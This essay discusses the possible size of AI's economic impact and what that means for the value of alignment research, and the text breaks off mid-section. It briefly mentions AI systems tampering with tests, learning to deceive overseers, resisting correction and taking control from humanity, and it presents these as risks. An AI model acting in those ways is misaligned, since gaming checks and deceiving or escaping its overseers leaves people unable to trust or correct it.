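# How large AI's impact could be, from the internet to the industrial revolution, and what that means for the value of alignment work

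## What it means for AI to be as big as the internet or the industrial revolution

The economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) is the change it brings to how much people produce, how fast production grows and who does the work. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree widely about how large it will be. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published estimates of the effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. At the low end, AI adds so little to growth that it would be hard to detect in economic statistics. At the high end, the world economy doubles every two or three years. People usually describe outcomes in between by comparing AI to the internet, electricity or the industrial revolution.

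The size of AI's impact matters outside economics because it is thought to affect the value of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The larger the change AI brings, the more seems to depend on whether it does what people meant it to do. Developers train a modern system on examples and scores rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the system picks up whatever behaviour earned good scores. A coding system scored on passing tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Researchers call failures like this misalignment, and they look for training methods that produce the intended behaviour and for ways to find out what a system has learned.

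### Transformative AI

The standard term for the large end of the range is "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His definition reflects a funder's need to compare causes by how many people each one affects, how deeply, and what its most extreme outcome would be, even an unlikely one. For changes in US policy, he had in mind gains worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he thought the right comparison was the biggest changes in history. Two of those had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so he saw no grounds for dismissing a third as unprecedented.

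"Comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three criteria, any one of which is enough. The first is that AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition on that scale. The second is that they could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition directly.

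The rough definition is about AI's effects on the world, while the criteria on science and jobs are about what AI systems can do. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, and much of the later disagreement among economists is about whether those capabilities would lead to those effects. Past automation is a reason to take the distinction seriously. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) write in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. Yet Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, estimate that technology in the developed world advanced at only about 2% a year over those two centuries. Automating most of a fixed list of tasks is evidently compatible with ordinary growth if it happens slowly and people move on to new tasks.

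Economists have therefore tended to include growth in their definitions of transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it by productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary. The 2024 draft mentions a much higher marker, output growth of 30% a year, or about ten times the average of the industrial age. Trammell and Korinek instead define the term by mechanism, calling AI transformative once it lets machines substitute for workers so closely that accumulating machines is enough to drive growth.

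In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most readers misunderstand Karnofsky's definition, imagining a smaller change than it describes. He does not blame them, since the common phrase "fourth industrial revolution" sounds like the same idea but usually refers to a far milder change. That numbering treats the electrical and digital eras as the second and third revolutions, on a par with the first. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the original industrial revolution was much larger than either.

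### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the confusion by grading the term. For them, any transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). This gives three levels:

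- *Narrowly transformative AI* irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign of it.
- *Radically transformative AI* is extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

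Karnofsky uses the middle label, "transformative AI", for what they call *radically* transformative AI. From here on, "transformative AI" without qualification has Karnofsky's meaning.

The historical comparisons are awkward under this scheme because electricity is a technology, whereas the industrial revolution was a period in which many technologies arrived together. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology, including steam, caused change on that scale. They suggest that AI may be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method that produces a group of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. They also leave open whether a smaller transformation has to come before a larger one. Steam power and the domestication of plants each began as one critical technology and led to much broader change, but nuclear weapons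 did not, at least not directly. If radical change can arrive without smaller changes first, a modest impact today is weak evidence that AI's later impact will be modest.

### The economist's vocabulary

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The examples in the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would therefore show that its effects will be broad, but their size could still be anywhere from that of the internet's effects to that of steam's. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose work Convergence Analysis summarises, reserves "revolutionary" for the few general-purpose technologies that support an especially fundamental change in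 how people produce things. His main examples are domesticated crops and the steam engine.

Economists mostly use productivity to measure economic impacts like these. Productivity growth limits how fast living standards can rise over the long run, according to a paper from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank (EIG, 2026). There are two common measures, which people often confuse. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more loaves per hour of work, its labour productivity rises, but some or all of the gain comes from the extra capital. If it bakes more loaves with the same staff and oven because someone found a better way to schedule the batches, the whole gain is TFP.

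For a whole economy the standard accounting is:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose that output and capital both grow by 3% a year and hours worked by 1%, and that labour earns 60% of income, the share Korinek and colleagues start from. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for TFP, while labour productivity grows by 2%. A forecast of half a point of extra TFP growth and a forecast of 0.8 points of extra labour productivity growth may therefore be equivalent, once firms have had time to invest.

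The other distinction is between a level effect, which raises output permanently but only once, and a growth effect, which makes output grow faster year after year. Suppose AI lets an economy produce 10% more than it otherwise would, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth is about one percentage point higher for the decade and then returns to its old rate. During those ten years, nobody could tell from the growth statistics whether the acceleration was permanent.

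The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which come from a research institute at the AI developer Anthropic, show how hard it is to distinguish lasting faster growth from a one-time rise in output. In their modest scenario, US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In their extreme scenario, it is 32% higher and the economy is growing by 15% a year. But the model stops in 2030, so it cannot show whether 15% growth would last. One mechanism in the model tends to produce a one-time rise, because a single increase in research resources raises the long-run stock of ideas but not the long-run rate at which they accumulate. For growth to stay higher in such a model, research input must keep rising faster than before.

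### The arithmetic of growth

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in size. An economy that grows at a rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 |

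The top two growth rates in the table are familiar. Technology in rich countries has advanced at about 2% a year since the industrial revolution, and the International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). China grew at close to 10% a year for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. No large economy has ever sustained 30%. Growth about ten times faster than in recent decades, often put at 30% a year or more, is called explosive growth. The last figure in the table shows why many economists find it hard to take seriously: the economy would become 700 times as large in the time it takes to pay off a 25-year mortgage.

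Trammell and Korinek, though, call steady annual growth of 2% or 3% a historical anomaly. Growth clearly accelerated with the industrial revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

### Three reference sizes

With this arithmetic it is possible to give the loose comparisons rough numerical meanings.

An *internet-sized* impact raises annual growth by up to about one percentage point for about a decade. This is a level effect, because growth then returns to its previous rate. For example, an economy that would have grown by 2% a year grows by 3% for ten years, which leaves it about 10% larger than it would have been. After 25 years, it is 1.8 times its starting size instead of 1.6.

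An *industrial-revolution-sized* impact is a lasting increase in the economy's growth rate to between two and five times its previous level. Growth of 2% a year would become 4% to 10%, making the economy 2.7 to 10.8 times its starting size after 25 years. The 2025 definition by Brynjolfsson and colleagues falls in this category. If total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year, their definition requires it to grow by 3% to 5%, which implies labour productivity growth of roughly 5% to 8% once investment catches up.

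Anything beyond that is *larger*, and explosive growth is the best-known example.

The first two are measured differently, one in percentage points and the other as a multiple, because the industrial revolution looks tiny in percentage points. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites estimates that productivity growth in England rose from about 2% to about 5% *per decade*. That is an increase of roughly 0.3 points a year, well short of one point. The industrial revolution was enormous because growth more than doubled and never went back, and because later accelerations built on it.

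These cut-offs are conventions, and other writers draw them elsewhere. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* also separates an AI that resembles earlier information technology, with a modest influence on long-run growth, from one that starts a new industrial revolution. But in its historical comparison, annual growth doubles in the digital era, from 1.2% to 2.5%, which would put computers in the industrial-revolution class. That comparison is poor evidence about the effect of computers, because it includes the effects of everything else that happened after 1970. Some estimates will also fall between the categories, such as a permanent gain of half a percentage point a year, and in those cases it is more useful to give the number than to choose a category.

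Output is also only one measure of impact. National accounts miss free digital goods and many improvements in quality, a problem that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, expect AI to make worse. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat economic indicators as stand-ins for welfare, which also depends on health, happiness and a sense of meaning. For anyone interested in alignment, the more serious omission is harm. Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI include a totalitarian state that uses AI to make its rule extremely stable, and an attacker who uses AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone. The totalitarian state might barely show up in growth statistics, while the virus would show up as a collapse.

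## Why the size of AI's impact is said to decide the value of alignment work

People who choose to work on alignment usually start from the size of AI's impact. In brief, they argue that AI will change the world enormously, that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend, and that somebody should find out. This leaves many steps unstated, so someone could agree with all of it and still sensibly do something else, for instance because they thought powerful AI was 500 years away or that developers would fix the problem without help.

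### The argument in full

Spelled out, the case for a particular person doing alignment research now depends on five claims:

1. AI that could do the intellectual work people do would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like today's.
2. It could plausibly arrive within about 50 years, and before anything else that would change the world as much.
3. Research done beforehand can make the outcome better.
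4. Developers will use good solutions once they exist.
5. The research this person has in mind is the useful kind.

All five claims have to be true, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 17% chance. That may still be enough to justify alignment work if the stakes are high.

"A big deal" can have a strict meaning: an event is a big deal if concrete plans that run past it make no sense. By this test, the internet was not a big deal for most people. A travel agent's 15-year plan from 1992 would have been useless by the end, but a plan to train as a nurse or pay off a house would have survived. The industrial revolution is a harder case because the test depends on speed as well as size. The revolution eventually changed nearly everything, but it took generations, and most people who lived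 through it could make five-year plans without considering it.

Timing matters because it is very hard for research done now to improve a single event more than 50 years away. Order also matters, because if an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a worldwide dictatorship with perfect surveillance were likely to come first, people who wanted to help would do better to work on that. The same is true of whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, because another kind of artificial mind would change much less in a world already full of cheap digital minds.

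The claim that early research helps is probably the easiest to doubt. People solve most problems when they reach them. Airlines don't need a research programme to make them fuel their planes, because they, their pilots and their passengers all want the planes fuelled. There are also few good examples of anyone solving a technical problem decades before it arose. Cryptographers designed codes to withstand quantum computers long before any quantum computer could break the existing ones, but they at least knew what a quantum computer would be. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) discusses another possible example, the ethical codes that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Some of those norms have lasted, though Lempel notes that the codes do not cover some experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

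One reason to start alignment work early is that nobody can solve even some easier versions of the problem. Suppose someone had an infinitely fast computer to design a drug with. They would still need a way to specify the task so that the result was what they meant. Progress on that ought to carry over, at least in part, to real systems, which are harder to work with. A second reason comes from computer security, where building a secure operating system from the beginning is far easier than securing a finished one, because early design decisions determine what anyone can later prove about it. Even so, a year of research on the critical systems themselves could easily be worth five or ten years of work done well beforehand.

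Whether developers adopt an alignment solution depends largely on how much extra money and time it requires, which researchers call the alignment tax. If an aligned system cost 10% more to build than a misaligned one, most developers would presumably pay, since they do not want a catastrophe. If it cost ten times as much, or took three years longer, a less careful competitor might well build a misaligned system first.

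80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a recent statement of the case by a careers advice organisation, devotes more of its argument to size and speed. It also has five premises. The first is that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields. The second is that this could set off a transformation like those that followed the plough and the steam engine, and the third is that the transformation could be extremely fast, especially if AI takes over AI research. The fourth is that such a change would bring existential risks, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of control over the future. The fifth is that work on these risks is tractable but neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important ones, while a single environmental organisation, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

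### What an hour of AI work costs

Whether human-level AI would be a big deal depends on its price, which is why Karnofsky's criterion about jobs includes a price, roughly the cost of employing people. To see how much price matters, we can consider a machine that can do any intellectual work an average person can, and vary the cost of getting an hour's worth of human work from it.

| Price per hour of work | Human comparison | Likely effect |
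|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Someone who earns $1 billion a year | Almost none, as nobody pays this for average ability |
| $100 | A trained professional in a rich country | Firms start to hire machines for skilled work |
| $10 | A low-paid worker in a rich country | Machines undercut most office workers |
| $1 | Well below rich-country wages | Intellectual work becomes almost free |

If the price halved every 18 months, it would take about 18 years to fall from $500,000 to $100 and another ten to reach $1. The machine would be a curiosity for most of the first 18 years, but a decade later it would have changed nearly every office job.

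Real prices can now be compared with these. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used data from METR, which tests AI systems, to estimate what AI agents cost for an "hour" of software engineering, meaning work that would take a person an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, and it failed half of those.

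Ord concluded that new abilities may at first be too expensive to use, so practical applications would lag behind test results. This is a real concern, but his figures for hard tasks are probably too high. He cautions that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and could be several times too high. His method also divides the spending limit per task by the length of task that an agent completes half the time, even though that limit has to be large enough to pay for successes on much longer tasks. Either way, the agents of 2025 were already in the lower half of the table for the work they did well. They had not transformed the economy because they could do only some of the tasks in most jobs, and could not do those reliably enough, rather than because of their price.

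### The value of research as a sum

The size of AI's impact enters the argument in several places at once, and a formula makes it easier to see where. For each possible size of impact *s*, multiply four quantities, then add up the results:

value of the research = Σ P(*s*) × M(*s*) × R(*s*) × L(*s*)

- P(*s*) is the probability that AI's impact turns out to be of size *s*. These probabilities add up to one.
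- M(*s*) is the chance that misalignment causes a lasting loss, given an impact of that size.
- R(*s*) is the share of the loss that the research prevents, beyond what developers would have prevented anyway.
- L(*s*) is the size of the loss, in whatever unit one uses to compare good causes, such as lives or dollars.

Evidence about growth and automation bears on P. L grows with the size of the impact, since a society that relies on AI for most of its work has more to lose than one that uses it to draft emails. But L has an upper limit, because human extinction is as bad after 5% growth as after 50%. M probably grows with the size of the impact too. 80,000 Hours argues that AI systems would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if they already had crucial roles in the economy.

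R is much harder to predict. If AI's impact is larger, systems that do as they are told are more profitable, so developers have more reason to solve alignment themselves and others have less to add. But developers also compete harder and are more tempted to skip precautions, which leaves more work for others. If the largest impacts are also the furthest in the future, today's research may be irrelevant to the systems that cause them.

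A large L is not enough to show that size decides the value of alignment work. If an impact a hundred times as large also made research a hundred times less able to affect the outcome, the value of the work would stay the same. R does not have to be big, though. In an interview with the writer Jay Michaelson, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours claimed only that people could improve the chances of a good transition "at least a little bit". If enough is at stake, even a small improvement is very valuable, provided the work does improve the chances.

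### Importance and leverage

The best-known objection is that people may not be able to make even that small difference. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel set out what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument. The argument was that effects on future generations matter most, that technology is likely to make the future very different, and that AI stands out among the technologies that could do so. Working on AI is therefore a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but rejected the inference, because a technology can change the world greatly without giving anyone much influence over how it changes.

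Garfinkel asked his audience to think of electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel, and to imagine what an individual could have done early on to improve their long-run effects. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well, with benefits that would last to today, had no obvious way to bring that about. He lacked what Garfinkel calls leverage, the ability of people acting now to change how something turns out, lastingly and in a direction they can foresee. Garfinkel argued that importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but not sufficient.

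In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he considered what an altruist of the time could have tried. One option was to help a preferred country take the lead, and another was to spread inventions more quickly, on the theory that faster growth does lasting good. But Britain's dominance had largely faded two centuries later, and existing institutions may have fixed the course of events so firmly that even a large organisation could not have changed it.

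The rise of farming is a more extreme case, and Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), explained why nobody could have steered it. The world consisted of many separate communities that could neither control one another nor make binding agreements. Once farming gave some groups an advantage, the others had to take it up or lose influence, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to hunt and gather. A community that refused would not have stopped farming from spreading. Even if a group had established better customs, those customs would probably have faded over the following centuries, especially without writing.

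This is a strong objection to the short form of the argument. AI may still offer leverage, but someone has to point to a specific way early action could have lasting effects. Garfinkel considered three such ways.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

AI could make the world less stable. Countries are likely to compete for its economic and military benefits, and the balance of power may shift as some pull ahead. Military uses could make attack easier or accidental escalation more likely. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back, which underwater drones that track submarines could threaten. Garfinkel found these worries plausible but so under-researched that nobody knew how worried to be. He noted that even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. Someone who wants to prevent war might also do more good by working on relations between the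 United States and China than on AI.

Better alignment would do little to remove the danger from a drone that finds submarines, because the drone is doing what its operators intend. Most of the harm from instability falls outside M in the formula.

Lock-in is an outcome that persists for a very long time and is hard to reverse. The US constitution has shaped politics for more than two centuries, and a few religions have lasted for thousands of years. Choices about how to design or govern AI might persist in the same way. Garfinkel was doubtful because history has very few examples on that scale, and even fewer where people could have known beforehand what would be good. Confucius might recognise some of his teaching in modern China, but ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years and its culture has little influence now. It is also hard to judge which features of today's world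 would still be desirable after everything around them had changed. Garfinkel thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, though he acknowledged that others disagreed.

The remaining possibility, and the one closest to alignment research, is an accident in which a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend and causes lasting harm. In the standard story, which Garfinkel traced mainly to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its owners give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve it.

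Garfinkel doubted several parts of this story. He thought sudden jumps in one system's ability were unlikely. He also objected that a system's aims and abilities develop together during training, whereas the story has developers build a capable machine and then insert a goal. In his question thread, he suggested that someone training a robot to clean houses by minimising dust would discover the flaw in that goal before the robot had learned to open doors, let alone take over the world. And although people cannot write down exactly what they want, machine learning is good at picking up things nobody can write down, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter.

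A catastrophe could therefore happen by accident only if a training method that looked promising produced extremely dangerous systems and nobody noticed until it was too late. Garfinkel was sceptical of both conditions. By 2020 he had cut his estimate of the chance of such accidents roughly tenfold, and he put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe over the next century at between 0.1% and 1%.

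Even so, Garfinkel was "fairly optimistic" about the work. He knew of no cause that was highly certain to improve the distant future, so he thought a plausible way of doing it was worth a lot. He also thought that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. If 80,000 Hours' later estimate of a few thousand is right, one more researcher probably adds less now than in 2018. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long term would probably do well to work on alignment, but he was not comfortable urging someone drawn to biology to give up work on pandemics for it.

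### Why AI might offer more leverage than steam

A member of Garfinkel's audience replied that AI differs from earlier technologies because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought people might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But he did not expect this to happen soon, and if it took a thousand years, he saw little that anyone could do about it today.

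80,000 Hours adds to this reply that advanced AI systems could be agents with goals of their own, able to do the most valuable kinds of intellectual work, perhaps without depending on people. One reason farming was impossible to steer is that customs drifted, with nothing to hold them in place. A capable AI system with the wrong goals, unlike a steam engine, would have a reason to keep things as they were and to resist correction. If such systems took control, they would make the result last, and how developers had trained them would have helped determine what that result was.

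Karnofsky offers a reason in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* why developers might train AI systems badly even if feedback works as well as Garfinkel suggested. When people are confused or misinformed about a question, they reward a system for giving the wrong answer, and so unintentionally train it to deceive them. The problem arises when systems do work that people cannot check. The helicopter is a poor guide to it because anyone can see whether a helicopter is still in the air. Karnofsky's seems the better account of the problem, and it does not require a sudden jump in ability, although people still disagree about whether the resulting systems would go as far as seizing control.

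Karnofsky also takes on the view that AI will only bring forward the future people would have had anyway. If that were right, there would be nothing special to prepare for. He lists several ways in which early choices could matter:

- Whoever develops powerful AI a few months ahead of others could end up with technology that is in effect hundreds of years more advanced.
- The first uses of AI could push society towards learning and truth-seeking, or towards manipulation.
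- Laws about the rights of AI systems, or of digital copies of people, could be hard to undo once there are billions of them.
- Attitudes that change slowly, such as concern for animals, might survive a period of very rapid technological change and shape what comes after it.

He admits that no one can say much about most of these. It is hard to know today which digital beings should have rights, or who would use enormous power well. He puts misaligned AI first partly because he is much more confident that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity in pursuit of their own goals. In Garfinkel's terms, preventing this is foreseeably good, while most other attempts to shape the future with AI do not clearly meet that condition.

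Lock-in also looks more likely if machines run the institutions. Under the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, which appears in *What is lock-in?*, a single AI-based authority at the top of the world order is enough for lock-in if its values do not change. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), institutions have been unstable in the past because foreign powers intervened, rulers grew old and died, or new technology favoured people with other values. Software does not age, and an institution made of it could keep an exact record of its founders' intentions and keep carrying them out. Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose founder programs it to return to an earlier state whenever the wrong party or religion gains ground.

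Showing that lock-in is possible does not show that it is likely, and Finnveden and colleagues treat its likelihood as a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson makes a weaker objection in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competition from aliens in about a billion years, so nothing would last forever. That hardly matters for deciding what to work on now, because a thousand years of lock-in would be long enough to matter.

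In the question thread, a reader suggested to Garfinkel that the comparison with farming and industry becomes weaker the faster AI takes off, and he agreed. If progress is sudden and concentrated, one community could become much more powerful than the rest, which would remove the competition that made earlier transitions so hard to steer. Whoever influenced that community's AI systems could then influence the long-run future. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, people would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. According to the summary in Forethought's *Our research*, people could not always leave these decisions to future AI systems.

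### What the evidence has to show

The size of AI's impact makes alignment research valuable only if the evidence supports the claims that the impact will be large, fast and permanent, and that people can influence it.

The case for alignment work requires a reasonable probability that AI's impact will be at least as large as the industrial revolution's. 80,000 Hours concedes that the risks are probably lower if AI changes the world only a little, or slowly, though it also thinks AI could be dangerous without transforming the economy. It considers even a 10% chance of a rapid and dramatic transformation enough to justify preparing for one.

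Speed covers two intervals: the time until very capable systems exist, and the time they then take to change the world. If the first is short, there is little time for research. If the second is long, people can see small failures and correct them before large ones occur, which is the main reason for Garfinkel's optimism about accidents. Institutions can take a long time to respond, as with global warming, where about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings and the Paris Agreement. A fast transition therefore has opposing effects on R, because it may give a few people unusual influence but leave them very little time to learn how to use it.

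Economic data can show a good deal about the size and speed of AI's impact but very little about its permanence. Growth could return to normal after a decade and still leave AI systems, or a small group of people, permanently in charge. It could also stay high for a century while people remained free to change course. The important questions are whether a misaligned system could keep whatever power it gained and whether people could still replace it.

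Evidence of influence would have to come mostly from alignment research. Methods developed on today's systems would need to work on more capable ones, with drawbacks that developers would accept. They would also need to be methods that developers would not have found in time by themselves.

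## What past technologies did to growth, and how long it took

Steam, electricity and computers are the technologies people most often compare AI to, and economic historians have estimated how much each of them added to growth. The amounts are smaller than most people would guess, and the largest gains came decades after the inventions. The industrial revolution as a whole was a far bigger change than any one of these technologies, so the size of AI's impact depends a lot on whether it resembles one of them or the whole revolution.

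### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1910. Crafts counted the gains from workers having more steam power and from each unit of power becoming cheaper to supply.

The period from 1870 to 1910 shows how the calculation works. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.09 percentage points a year. Meanwhile the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00, after adjusting for inflation. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use by the end, that saved about £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year. Crafts did the same for the other periods and for the railways,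 with these results in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution. Steam power per worker grew by about 4% a year before 1800, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income, so steam added only about 0.004 percentage points to annual growth.

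Steam engines remained a small part of the economy because for a long time they were poor value for money. Water power was often cheaper, and steam did not match it in total horsepower until 1830. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned much less, but textile mills could not use them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his engine, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

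Over the 150 years, these contributions compound to a rise of about 23% in labour productivity. This leaves out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and cities that better engines made possible. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would increase steam's estimated impact but shift it even later.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80% of the power that drove American factory machines. Electric motors provided less than 5%, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. By 1929, electric motors provided 78% of factory power.

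Much of the delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The big change was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and made the shafts unnecessary. Factories could then have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without shutting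 down the rest. But few owners wanted to scrap a working plant to get these advantages, so unit drive spread mainly when firms built new factories in the 1920s.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how productivity rose after the redesign. TFP in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing, and TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by about 2% a year over the decade. It was also brief, as manufacturing TFP growth fell to about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937.

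Electricity was only one of the causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers more reason to use labour carefully and keep good workers. Britain's factories were about as electrified as America's by the end of the 1930s, but its manufacturing TFP growth never came near 5%. It rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that schooling partly explains the difference. American high schools were producing workers who could readily learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them.

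### Computers and the internet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, in an International Monetary Fund magazine). Firms had been buying computers for years, yet US productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. This became known as Solow's paradox.

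The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 with the example of electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Computers were at a similar stage. In 1979 they supplied about 0.5% of the services that US firms got from their equipment, and by 1990 they supplied about 14%.

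Crafts argued instead that computers had been doing rather well. Using estimates by two Federal Reserve economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, he put the contribution of information and communications technology (ICT) to US labour productivity growth at 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990. That is nearly twice steam's contribution in its best two decades, and the period includes the years Solow was complaining about. Crafts suggested that the real puzzle might be why people had expected so much.

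ICT's contribution then rose to 0.87 points a year in the early 1990s and to 1.79 between 1996 and 2001. Over these 28 years, the contributions compound to about 30%, more than steam added in 150 years. Some of this difference arises because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and Crafts's figures for steam have no full equivalent. He reckoned that the adjustment added up to about 0.2 points a year. Without it, ICT would have added roughly as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

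Overall productivity growth surged from around 1995 until about 2004. Output per hour in US business grew by 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2001, up from about 1.5% a year in the early 1990s. Growth then fell back to roughly its earlier rate after the surge and stayed there as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Economists still disagree about why the surge ended.

One extra percentage point a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 9% higher than it would have been. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, cites a technology-policy think tank's broader estimate, which covers a longer period. It found that information technology had raised US GDP by about 14% by 2010, or about $2 trillion a year. Both gains are large, but they are increases in the level of output, not in its long-run growth rate. A forecast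 that extrapolated the growth of the late 1990s would have been much too high by 2010.

### The productivity J-curve

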